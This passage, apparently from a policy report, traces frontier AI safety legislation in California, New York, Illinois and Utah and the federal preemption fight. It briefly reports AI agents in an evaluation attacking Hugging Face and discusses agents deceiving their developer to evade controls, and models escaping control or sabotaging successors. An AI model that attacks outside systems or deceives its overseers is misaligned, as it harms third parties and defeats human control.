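After the veto, Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. The group's final report, published in June 2025, did not endorse any bill. It recommended that developers disclose how they assess and manage risk, that the state collect reports of incidents, and that the law protect whistleblowers. It also favored testing by independent third parties, on the grounds that developers alone can't fully understand the risks of such a new technology. The report cited the example of the tobacco industry, which had hidden its own research on smoking and cancer.

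SB 53 was already before the legislature by then. Its first version contained only whistleblower protections and a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups. Both came from SB 1047, and neither met much opposition. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), written for an April hearing, lists Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action as sponsors and reports no opposition received in time for the hearing. The Senate passed the bill 37 to 0 on May 28.

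When the senators cast that vote, the bill did not yet require safety plans, transparency reports or incident reports. Later analyses print the vote at the top of the page, so it is easy to mistake for a vote on those requirements. Wiener announced the additions on July 9, three weeks after the working group's report. Encode AI (2025) said in a press release that the additions would write into law the voluntary commitments of Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The sponsors told the Assembly that the new duties were minimal compared with what companies were already doing.

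The Assembly's privacy committee, chaired by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, then made the bill stronger. Its staff argued that nobody would expect complete honesty from students grading their own exams, and Wiener agreed to add annual third-party audits. He also agreed to require developers to disclose whether they could shut a model down, and to tell the state the first time a model crossed one of their own danger thresholds. The audits would start in 2030, because commenters on the working group's draft had warned that there were too few qualified auditors and no settled standards.

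The table shows SB 53 after those July amendments, between the bill that Newsom vetoed and the law that he signed.

| Provision | SB 1047 | SB 53, July 2025 | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in annual revenue | Over 10^26 operations; main duties only above $500 million in annual revenue |
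| Third-party audits | Required | Required yearly from 2030 | Not required |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | Developer must disclose whether it can | No provision |
| Internal use of models | No use of a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Developer publishes its risk assessments | Developer sends the state confidential summaries |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Same deadlines, but fewer kinds of incident |
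| Whistleblowers | Employees may report violations to the state | Employees, contractors and advisers | Only employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of the cost of training compute, then 30 percent | $10,000 to $10 million, depending on the violation | $1 million per violation |

### What the trade associations got in September

Most of the cuts came in a single set of amendments on September 5, 2025. These changed the bill so much that the Assembly sent it back to the privacy committee for a second hearing on September 11. According to CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), Bauer-Kahan allowed two witnesses per side, with two minutes each. The Assembly passed the bill the next day, 45 to 7 according to the Senate's floor analysis, so the public had a week to study the version that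 became law.

The committee's September analysis attributes the changes to "opposition concerns", and many match requests that the California Chamber of Commerce and its partners made in July. They objected to defining contractors as employees in the whistleblower rules and suggested another term that would still have covered both groups of workers, but the amendments went further and removed contractors altogether. They objected to letting the attorney general redefine who was covered, and the final text has the Department of Technology make recommendations to the legislature instead. They wanted companies to be able to rely on the model cards they already publish, and the law lets a company put its transparency report inside one. They also got exceptions for information that is already public and for honest mistakes in a company's statements about risk.

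They didn't get everything. The revenue test and the separate whistleblower rules for AI companies stayed. The trade associations had asked for 60 days to correct a violation before any fine. The July text gave developers 30 days to correct the most minor violations and capped the penalty for those at $10,000. The signed law has no such grace period and sets a single cap of $1 million, with the amount depending on severity. This cut the maximum fine for repeatedly and knowingly endangering people by 90 percent. But it could leave a company that merely filed a document late worse off, and the trade associations complained about this.

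A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for a company just over the revenue threshold. The largest developers would hardly notice it. Bad publicity or a lawsuit by the attorney general may worry them more.

Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, opposed the bill outright. It argued that the definition of catastrophic risk was vague and that developers would spend their time planning for speculative harms. It also criticized a threshold based on $100 million in computing costs, which had been in the spring version but had since been removed. Its complaint about burdens on startups was weak because the bill covered only developers that trained a model using more than 10^26 operations.

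The Chamber of Commerce's coalition had a better argument about security, comparing the publication of a developer's defenses to a bank posting a plan of its security cameras online. The law partly addresses this concern by letting companies redact details to protect cybersecurity, trade secrets, public safety or national security, as long as they explain the redaction and keep the full document for five years.

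Some less noticed changes affect what counts as a catastrophe. In July the bill's list of dangerous capabilities included the ability to "assist in a cyberattack", but the signed law's definition of a catastrophe covers a cyberattack only if the model acts with no meaningful human oversight. If a criminal used a frontier model to help attack a power grid and approved each step himself, the attack would appear to fall outside that definition, even if it killed more than 50 people. Several companies plan for such attacks anyway, but the law doesn't clearly require them to.

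### What the sponsors kept and gave up

The sponsors' main success in the final negotiations was keeping some coverage of developers' internal use of their models. A developer may use a new model inside the company for months before releasing it, for example to write code or do AI research. A law that applied only after release would not cover a model that escaped control or sabotaged its successor during that time. SB 53 requires a large developer to report what its assessments of these risks have found to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets.

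In their September letter, the trade associations called quarterly summaries unnecessary and warned that hackers or foreign governments might steal them, which supports part of Revanur's claim that advocates saved this provision from industry. But nobody outside the government will see the summaries, which are exempt from California's public records law.

The groups had evidently decided to seek a law without audits before the opposition forced them to, although sponsors and journalists usually describe audits as the main thing the groups gave up. The groups had wanted audits, which were in SB 1047, but the text that the sponsors welcomed on July 9 had none. The committee added them a week later, and Wiener removed them seven weeks after that. The requirement would not have started until 2030, so removing it changed nothing for the law's first four years.

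Other losses mattered sooner. The state no longer routinely learns when a model first crosses a developer's danger threshold, which might have been its earliest warning. The groups also lost a provision in the July version of the bill that counted theft of a model's weights as an incident whether or not anyone got hurt.

The narrower bill attracted new supporters. Anthropic, the Future of Life Institute and the state's labor federation were not on the committee's list of supporters in July but were on it by September. In its letter, Anthropic praised SB 53 for relying on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. After the signing, Wiener similarly contrasted the new law, which he said was about transparency, with the earlier bill, which was about liability, according to Fortune (2025). Encode's Sunny Gandhi called the law a win for both California and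 the AI industry. Few advocates of SB 1047 would have called that bill a win for the industry, and Gandhi's phrase shows how far the sponsors had moved toward a law that companies could accept.

### Does a weak law set a low standard?

One objection to SB 53 is that it may do harm by making current practice look sufficient. A company can truthfully say that it obeys California's AI safety law even if its safety plan is poor, because the law sets no minimum standard for the plan. The company can also weaken the plan later, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Legislators who have already voted for an AI safety law may also feel less pressure to pass a better one.

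Anthropic answered part of this in its letter, arguing that as models grow more powerful, competition will tempt developers to cut back their safety work and disclosures. It argued that a legal duty to disclose reduces that temptation because it binds every large rival. Revanur responds by asking for more as the risks grow.

The evidence since 2025 supports both sides. California didn't stop at SB 53, and Illinois has since required audits from 2028, two years before California's would have begun. In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that it was time to go "beyond transparency" and called for mandatory outside testing with power to block a dangerous model's release. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) quotes him at length. Anthropic had got the disclosure law it wanted nine months earlier, so its call for much stricter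 rules is hard to reconcile with the idea that a weak law ends the debate.

But the same committee noted that California still had no requirement for independent audits, despite several bills proposing one. SB 53 was in force for part of the period when, by ARI's account, the leading developers retreated from their safety commitments. The law can make such a retreat public, but it can't prevent one if the company rewrites its plan first. It also bars California's cities and counties from regulating frontier models themselves.

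The objection seems right about what SB 53 requires but too pessimistic about what legislators will do next. If the sponsors had insisted on SB 1047 again in 2025, they would probably have got nothing, because the governor who had vetoed it was still in office.

### SB 53 in its first year

The law took effect on January 1, 2026. The public can read the companies' frameworks and transparency reports, but not the reports of critical safety incidents, the whistleblowers' complaints to the attorney general or the summaries on internal use. The state's first public account of incidents and complaints is due on January 1, 2027, and will contain only anonymous totals. It's therefore too early to say whether developers are using the reporting system or whether it works.

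The state also needs staff to carry out the law. Before the September amendments moved incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services, the Department of Justice estimated that it would need eight staff, at about $2 million a year, and said it couldn't absorb the cost. The estimate for planning CalCompute was $2.5 million, and that part of the law has no effect until the legislature funds it.

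In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Whether OpenAI had to report the attack depends on how the law defines a critical safety incident. Under the signed law, losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so a break-in that harmed only computers and data wouldn't qualify on that ground. It might have qualified under the July 2025 draft, which included damage to property. OpenAI might still have had to report the attack if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls and this materially raised catastrophic risk. Even then, lawyers could argue over whether the attack fell under an exception for tests designed to bring out that kind of deception.

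### The audit laws of 2026

On September 9, 2026, Newsom signed two bills on outside audits of AI, a subject SB 53 had left out. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, has the state's Government Operations Agency certify "independent verification organizations", which assess the safety of AI systems. AB 1405, by Bauer-Kahan, has the same agency create a public registry of AI auditors. McNerney and Bauer-Kahan had amended the bills to work together, according to MLex, a regulatory news service. Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor, and McNerney's office describes SB 813 as a voluntary framework.

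Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes this kind of independent verification, sponsored SB 813. None of SB 53's three sponsors did, although the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) records that Wiener voted for the bill in committee in 2025. The Assembly committee reported in July 2026 that a variety of AI safety groups supported SB 813 and that technology trade associations opposed it. The Senate had passed it 31 to 7, a more divided vote than the one on SB 53.

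The June 2026 text described two levels of checking. An ordinary auditor would check whether a system met California's legal requirements. A verification organization would check whether it went well beyond them, by looking at the foreseeable risks, the developer's safeguards and whether the remaining risk was acceptable given who might get hurt. The second check is closer to what safety groups want, because an audit under the July version of SB 53 would have covered only whether a company had followed its own plan clearly and faithfully.

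The state has until January 1, 2028, to certify the verification organizations, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office. The auditors' registry is due a year later, according to CalMatters' summary of AB 1405. CIO Dive reported that the registry must include standards for auditors' independence, transparency and integrity. The agency estimated that a 2025 version, which also let the public report misconduct by auditors, would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025).

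Safety groups have a good reason to support even a voluntary system. Opponents of mandatory audits argued in 2025 that there weren't enough competent auditors, and that argument will be harder to make once the state has certified some. But companies could pay for a favorable assessment and advertise it as state approval. To guard against this, the June text required a prominent notice that the state doesn't endorse any AI system.

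Auditors' independence will also be difficult to define. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, used an OpenAI model to investigate the Hugging Face attack. The model belonged to the same family as the ones that had carried out the attack, and OpenAI provided about $400,000 worth of access for free. METR could hardly have afforded the work otherwise, but it relied on the company under investigation for its main tool. California's new rules will have to specify whether auditors may accept such help.

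## What happened in New York, Illinois and Utah?

New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws that mostly follow California's 2025 law, SB 53. A similar bill in Utah died in 2026 without a floor vote after the White House opposed it. New York's legislature had passed a much stricter bill, but Governor Kathy Hochul insisted on something close to California's text. Illinois took that text and added a yearly independent audit. Advocates say each state law makes the next one easier to pass. That is probably true in states whose leaders already favor regulation, but an earlier law can also keep a later one from being stricter.

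### The bill New York's legislature passed

Assembly Member Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes, both Democrats, sponsored the RAISE Act. Bores, who has a master's degree in machine learning and once worked at the data company Palantir, thought AI companies weren't living up to the safety commitments they had made to the White House in 2023. According to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, he gave the leading developers a draft in the fall of 2024 and another that December, and some sent back substantial comments. (An industry super PAC later opposed his run for Congress.)

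Early drafts of the RAISE Act included third-party audits and whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Neither was in the version that both chambers passed in the summer of 2025, so Hochul did not remove them.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) still barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. "Deploy" included a company's own use of the model, except for development and testing. SB 53 has no such rule, so a California developer whose tests reveal a serious danger may release the model if its own safety plan allows it.

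The bill also covered some models made by distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a large one to get similar abilities for much less money. It would have treated a distilled model as a frontier model if the computing power used to train it cost more than $5 million. This partly answered the trade associations' complaint that size thresholds miss small but dangerous models.

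The bill's weak point was that it didn't define "unreasonable". Ranjit Singh of Data & Society, a think tank, told Transformer that much would depend on how the state attorney general interpreted "reasonable". Many laws have this problem, but courts have spent decades working out what reasonable care means for a driver or a doctor, and they have never had to decide what it means for a frontier AI developer.

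### The campaign for Hochul's signature

Labor groups, startups, investors and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton supported the bill. Transformer cites a poll in which 84 percent of New Yorkers backed it. Encode pushed for the bill and counts it among its successes, but Encode's role is harder to document than in California, where it was an official sponsor of SB 53.

NetChoice and Chamber of Progress, two technology trade associations, asked Hochul to veto the RAISE Act. The American Innovators Network, a lobbying group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, was especially active. It signed contracts worth more than $250,000 with firms to lobby in New York in 2025. It also spent over $100,000 on online ads against the RAISE Act and other state bills, including nearly $60,000 on Google ads that appeared more than six million times. Some of its Facebook ads gave voters a form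 letter to send to the governor.

Gounardes said he hadn't seen lobbying this intense since his bill on children's use of social media two years earlier. Still, the network's known spending was less than ARI paid its outside lobbyists in 2024. Even a campaign that small can matter in a state capital, particularly when it needs to persuade only one person.

### What Hochul changed

Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's law, according to MultiState. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) describes a stalemate in which she treated her rewrite as her best offer and legislators couldn't accept it. Legislative leaders then won back some provisions, and she signed the bill on December 19, 2025.

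The table compares the bill the legislature passed with the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which replaced it. The source for the final law's penalties is BillTrack50 (2026), a bill-tracking service.

| Subject | Passed in 2025 | In force from January 1, 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Over $100 million spent on computing power to train frontier models | Main duties only above $500 million in annual revenue |
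| Dangerous models | No deployment at an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No such ban; the developer must follow its own published plan |
| Theft of model weights | Reportable if it shows an increased risk of critical harm | Reportable only if it causes death or injury |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if people are in imminent danger |
| Internal use | Covered by the ban, except for development and testing | Confidential risk summaries to the state |
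| State oversight | Attorney general and homeland security division | New office in the Department of Financial Services, with power to make rules |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The biggest loss was the ban on deploying dangerous models. Because the amendments replaced a spending test with a revenue test, the law's main duties also do not apply to companies that train large models but sell little. Transformer gave the example of Safe Superintelligence, the startup run by OpenAI cofounder Ilya Sutskever. The amendments delayed the law too, which would originally have taken effect in March 2026, 90 days after it was signed.

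New York's final law is still stronger than California's in several ways. Developers must report incidents sooner, and they face a higher fine for a second violation. They need the new office's agreement to send internal-use summaries less often than every three months, whereas in California they can set another reasonable schedule themselves. The office's power to make rules could matter most, since it may let the state add detail without another vote. But New York has nothing like SB 53's whistleblower protections, as *The new frontier* (Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) points out.

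Hochul wrote in her approval memo that the bill would have imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine. That is a fair criticism of the word "unreasonable", but it doesn't explain why she cut the fines by 90 percent or used a revenue test, because the original bill was already specific on both points. Andrews attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Hochul also wanted a common standard with California, and either motive would have led to much the same text.

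### How Illinois got its audits

Illinois legislators had several approaches to choose from in 2026. Representative Daniel Didech, a Democrat, proposed the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, which combined audits with child protection plans. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* would have shielded developers from liability for critical harms they didn't cause intentionally or recklessly, as long as they published a safety protocol and a transparency report.

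The legislature settled on SB 315, which includes audits but not the child protection plans or the shield. Digital Policy Alert's *Organisational requirement in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)* records that a floor amendment replaced the bill's entire text before the Senate passed it on May 21. The legislature finished work on it eight days later. Only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it, and the House vote was unanimous, according to *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6.

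SB 315 applies to the same developers as California's SB 53 and takes effect in two stages. From January 1, 2027, large developers must register with the state's emergency management agency and share the cost of administering the law. Incident reporting and whistleblower protections also begin then. A year later, large developers must also publish a safety plan and hire an auditor. Since the same companies already publish plans under SB 53, the delay mainly affects the audits.

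Each year the developer must hire an auditor with experience in frontier model safety. The auditor examines internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real authority. The auditor then writes a signed report, which must list any material departure from the law or from the developer's plan and explain why it happened. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

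Suppose a company's plan promises outside testers two weeks with each new model, but the company gives them three days. The auditor should report that, and the attorney general could then sue the company for breaking its plan, with a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. If the plan had promised only three days, the auditor would have nothing to report.

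State officials may not see everything the auditor found, because the Illinois General Assembly let the company redact trade secrets and security details even from the copy of the report that officials can request. An official who suspects a redaction hides a serious problem will have to press the company for more or go to court.

### Who wanted SB 315

Scott Wisor, policy director at Secure AI Project, helped shape SB 315, and Encode also pushed for it. Wisor called the law a huge step forward but wanted outside evaluators to judge a model's risks and whether it is ready for release. TechNet, a trade group of technology executives, objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification. The objection applies better to Wisor's proposal than to SB 315, whose auditors mostly check whether a company did what it promised.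 But those auditors must still decide what counts as "substantially" complying, and they may disagree.

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill. Caitlin Niedermeyer, of OpenAI's Global Affairs team, told a Senate committee in April that the federal government was well placed to lead, but that Illinois, California and New York could create "a de facto national direction of travel" if their laws were aligned. Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40 percent of the US market for AI. For a company that must follow California's rules anyway, a nearly identical law in Illinois adds few new obligations and makes a conflicting law elsewhere less likely.

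That explains why OpenAI would accept a state law, but not why it accepted audits, which it had opposed in California. Revanur credits pressure for the change. The bill also helps developers by letting them comply with a federal law instead, if one comes to require equivalent audits and incident reports. OpenAI wanted national rules, so it could treat SB 315 as temporary.

Anthropic had fewer reasons to hesitate. Its chief executive was already calling for stricter rules than these, and the company had the same commercial interest in SB 315 as in SB 53. It sent representatives to the signing.

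### Utah's bill

Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who had worked in technology sales at Google, introduced HB 286 in January 2026. Utah Policy's *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public* reprints his announcement, in which he claimed that 90 percent of Utah voters supported the bill.

The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) would have required large developers to publish a safety plan much like the one California requires. A developer whose chatbot had at least a million monthly users and was likely to attract minors would also have needed a child protection plan. It would have had 15 days to report a safety incident, including one in which a chatbot caused a child severe emotional distress. Fines would have matched those in New York and Illinois, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for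 later ones.

HB 286 didn't require audits, but in some ways it was stricter than the laws in the other states. It would have counted theft of model weights as an incident even if nobody got hurt, as well as a loss of control that only showed a greater risk of catastrophe. It would also have protected any employee who reported a danger, whereas California and Illinois protect only those whose jobs involve these risks.

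A House committee approved the bill 8–0 on January 27, with two members not voting, according to the Utah House of Representatives (2026). On February 12 the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs wrote to Kirk Cullimore Jr., the Republican majority leader of the state Senate, that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", but gave no legal argument. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that White House officials had spent two weeks urging Fiefia to drop the bill and had not suggested any changes.

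The letter came too late to have caused the first delay. FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) shows that the House "circled" the bill, or put off debate on it, on February 5. Utah Public Radio's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026) places the letter before the delay, but the legislative record doesn't support that order. Federal pressure may still explain the delay, because the private calls to Fiefia had probably begun by then. That pressure is also the most likely reason the House never returned to the bill.

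The bill never reached the state Senate. The House filed it with its failed bills on March 6, according to BillTrack50's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) incorrectly reports that it died in the Senate.

*As White House blocks Utah AI bill* (Cabrera, 2026) reported that House Speaker Mike Schultz said he could understand the administration's concerns about states telling the federal government what to do on national security. The text of HB 286 gives little support for those concerns. The bill put duties on companies, excluded lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk and let companies redact anything that could harm national security. Republican leaders in Utah objected more broadly to state rules on AI development, which they feared would drive companies abroad. Fiefia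 answered that he was only asking companies to explain how they would keep people safe and to report incidents.

Meanwhile, the House passed Fiefia's other AI bill, on companion chatbots for children, and Schultz promised to keep studying HB 286. HB 286 had gained allies by covering both child safety and catastrophic risk, but legislators still advanced the first cause and shelved the second. ParentsRISE!, a parents' group that campaigns for online safety, didn't treat the chatbot bill as a substitute. It wrote to the governor and legislative leaders asking them to revive HB 286, which it called "the bare minimum".

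Despite opposing the White House, Fiefia beat sitting state senator Dan McCay in the June Republican primary with 69.5 percent of the vote, and he will enter the state Senate in 2027. In February he said he hoped to find common ground with the administration. At the end of November, Broadband Breakfast still treated it as an open question whether he would introduce a new frontier AI bill.

### Why two states succeeded

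Party control clearly mattered because it determined who set the agenda. Democrats ran both chambers in Illinois and New York and had little reason to defer to President Trump, while Utah's Republican leaders could stop a bill quietly by never calling a vote. Yet every Republican who voted on SB 315 in the Illinois House supported it, and Utah's committee approved HB 286 with no votes against. Because the full Utah House never voted on HB 286, nobody knows whether it would have passed there.

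Illinois Governor JB Pritzker supported SB 315 and blamed Congress for not passing a similar bill. New York Governor Kathy Hochul used the threat of a veto to rewrite the RAISE Act. Utah Governor Spencer Cox had argued that states should protect children from AI, but HB 286 never reached him.

Support from the companies helps explain the easy votes in Illinois, because legislators could back SB 315 without seeming hostile to the industry. It can't explain the outcome in Utah, where Axios and Cabrera describe pressure from the White House and don't mention any lobbying by developers. A bill may therefore need to avoid determined opposition from the president's party as well as from the companies, at least where that party is in charge.

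### Does each law make the next one easier?

Revanur told 80,000 Hours that states gain confidence when they see another governor win credit for signing an AI law and another legislature withstand the lobbying. She said Encode's work was easier in New York and Illinois because of California.

Insiders told Transformer that an outright veto of New York's RAISE Act had become unlikely, especially after California's SB 53 became law. But New York's legislature had passed its stricter bill before Newsom signed SB 53, which then gave Hochul a milder text to insist on. Without SB 53, she might have vetoed the bill, as Newsom vetoed SB 1047, so the safety groups may still have come out ahead even though the stricter text did not become law.

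Illinois is the best evidence for Revanur's view. It took the shared text and added the audits that California had removed, with the support of a company that had once opposed them. But other things had also changed by then. Anthropic had announced Mythos, its model for finding software vulnerabilities, and Didech alluded to it at the signing as proof that the dangers were real. Apart from the audits, the Illinois law, SB 315, stays close to its predecessors. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes the three laws as very similar in scope and substance. Illinois didn't bring back New York's ban on deploying dangerous models, and it copied the other two states' narrow rule on stolen model weights.

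California's example may have hurt the bill in Utah. Axios noted that HB 286 echoed California's SB 53, which David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had criticized for adding to a patchwork of state rules. Each similar law brings the states closer to setting a national standard without Congress. That prospect appealed to OpenAI in Illinois, but it also gave the administration a reason to stop the bill early in Utah, where it had influence.

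## How did the groups resist federal preemption of state AI laws?

Republicans in Congress tried and failed twice in 2025 to block state AI laws, first through the budget bill and then through the annual defense bill. ARI and Encode helped organize the opposition, though governors, state attorneys general and a few Republican senators had more direct power over the result. President Trump has since pursued the same goal through executive action, but by the end of November 2026 this had not led to a court ruling against any state AI law.

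Preemption became the groups' main federal fight because their biggest wins are all in state law. A short provision in a budget bill could have made those laws unenforceable without replacing them with federal safety rules. Revanur told 80,000 Hours that state laws also give advocates leverage. Opponents of preemption can reject any federal law weaker than what the states already have. Without California's law, Congress might have felt free to pass a voluntary framework.

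### The House text

In mid-May 2025 the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state and local laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems". The House passed the budget bill containing it on May 22, 215 to 214, after adding an exemption for laws with criminal penalties, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. At that point SB 53 contained no safety-plan requirement and New York's legislature hadn't yet passed the RAISE Act. States would have had little reason to pass such laws under the moratorium, because they could have enacted them but not enforced them.

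The moratorium covered far more than laws on frontier models. In *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* (2025), Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, listed dozens of laws the moratorium would or might affect. They included Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, city bans on rent-setting software, privacy rules in 17 states that let people opt out of automated profiling, and Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects singers from imitations of their voices. This breadth gave the safety groups allies whom warnings about catastrophic risk would not have recruited.

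In June, 260 state lawmakers from all 50 states signed a letter asking Congress to drop the moratorium. The signers were 130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent, according to MacKenzie's *State Lawmakers Urge Congress to Drop AI Law Preemption*. A Republican from South Carolina and a Democrat from South Dakota led the letter. *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress* names Encode and ARI among the organizers, along with Common Sense Media, Mothers Against Media Addiction and the Transparency Coalition. Forty state attorneys general had already written to Congress in May.

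ARI's Carson said there was room to debate overriding "a targeted set" of state laws if Congress also passed a federal framework. He objected that this proposal was too broad and offered no federal rules in return.

### The Senate's changes

The Senate can pass a budget bill by a simple majority, but the Byrd Rule excludes provisions that aren't mainly about the budget. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, therefore made the moratorium a condition of receiving federal money. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that his first version would have barred states that regulate AI from a $42 billion broadband fund, and that a later version applied only to a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure.

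The groups disputed how much the later text put at risk. ARI's chief lobbyist, Doug Calidas, warned in Axios' *AI moratorium rebranded temporary pause* (2025) that the administration could take back existing broadband grants and restore them only to states that accepted the pause. Cruz revised the text and said it did not affect existing grants, but LawAI still thought a court would most likely read it as covering the full $42.45 billion. The difference mattered because a rich state could easily forgo a share of $500 million, but few could ignore the loss of their broadband grants.

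Other groups supplied most of the visible public pressure. Mothers Against Media Addiction, Common Sense Media and Public Citizen gathered more than 60,000 signatures on a petition. ARI says in *Last Minute AI Law Preemption May Sneak into the NDAA* that it helped collect over 25,000 petitions from voters. Megan Garcia had sued the maker of a chatbot that she said pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself. She wrote that the moratorium would give companies "a license to develop and market dangerous products with impunity", according to PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*.

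Republican opposition was probably more dangerous to Cruz. Seventeen Republican governors objected, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium, For Now*. Senators Marsha Blackburn, Ron Johnson and Josh Hawley also objected. The budget bill later passed the Senate only because the vice president broke a 50–50 tie, so its managers had few votes to spare.

### A compromise that lasted a day

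On Sunday, June 29, Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, announced a deal with Cruz. It cut the moratorium to five years and let states enforce laws on children's online safety and on people's names, images and likenesses, as long as those laws did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI.

The next day a coalition of over 130 organizations (2025) sent Senate leaders a letter attacking that condition. Common Sense Media, Encode, the Young People's Alliance and ARI headed the list of signers. They argued that a law written to deal with AI burdens AI by design. For example, if Tennessee used the ELVIS Act against a company whose software clones a singer's voice, the company could reply that the act burdens AI much more than anything else. The exemption could then fail in the cases Blackburn wanted it to cover.

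The letter discusses children, artists and consumers at length but never mentions frontier models or catastrophic risk, although the Future of Life Institute was among its signers. The safety groups were relying on other groups' arguments to protect the laws they hoped to pass later. Those arguments were sincere and relevant to the bill, but the letter's success is weak evidence of how many senators would have acted to protect a law like SB 53.

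Blackburn abandoned the deal that Monday night. She said the language was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most" (Hendrix, 2025, *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*). She then joined Cantwell in an amendment to remove the moratorium, which the Senate adopted 99 to 1 early on July 1. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted against it.

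That margin exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz himself voted to remove the provision once the deal had collapsed. In Communications Daily's *Senate Sends Reconciliation Package Back to House With 800 MHz Pipeline* (2025), he claimed that the deal "would have passed easily" and blamed "outside interests". Cruz had no reason to flatter the advocates, so his account is better evidence of their influence than their own claims. But he did have a reason to blame outsiders instead of his own text, and he didn't single out ARI or Encode.

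### The defense bill

Supporters of preemption tried again in November 2025, when Trump urged Congress to block state AI laws and suggested using the National Defense Authorization Act. White House adviser David Sacks led the effort with help from Republican leaders. Meta, OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz had argued for a federal standard that would override state rules, according to Insurance Journal's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). Some drafts included a narrow set of federal standards, which the summer's moratorium had lacked.

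The groups used the same methods as in June. ARI organized another letter from state lawmakers, which eventually had more than 290 signers. Faith leaders, unions and whistleblowers sent separate letters.

On December 2, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption, but that Republicans were still looking for another. MacKenzie reports in *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA* that Carson credited a "movement" of parents, workers and state lawmakers. Insurance Journal gives more weight to members of the defense committees in both chambers, who didn't want the provision in their bill. The two explanations are compatible, since a disputed provision can endanger the whole bill. The committees had no general objection to legislating on AI. Kraus (2026) reports in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* that the final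 act contains a title on AI and other emerging technologies.

### Trump's executive actions

Work on an executive order began before the defense bill failed. A draft leaked on November 20, and the White House apparently paused it, according to DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025). Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, and two further steps followed in 2026.

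| Action | What it does | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14365 (December 11, 2025) | Tells agencies to sue states, withhold some broadband money and look for federal rules that override state ones | None by itself; a court or a valid federal rule would have to displace each law |
| White House framework (March 20, 2026) | Recommends that Congress preempt many state AI laws | None unless Congress enacts it |
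| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed policy statement (July 1, 2026) | Argues that existing federal law already overrides some state AI laws | None as a proposal; a final version would give the agency's reading of the law, which courts could reject |

The order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), creates a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws. It also directs the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state laws and, as far as federal law allows, to deny the states that have them any broadband money left over after construction. That money came to about $21 billion nationwide, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise*.

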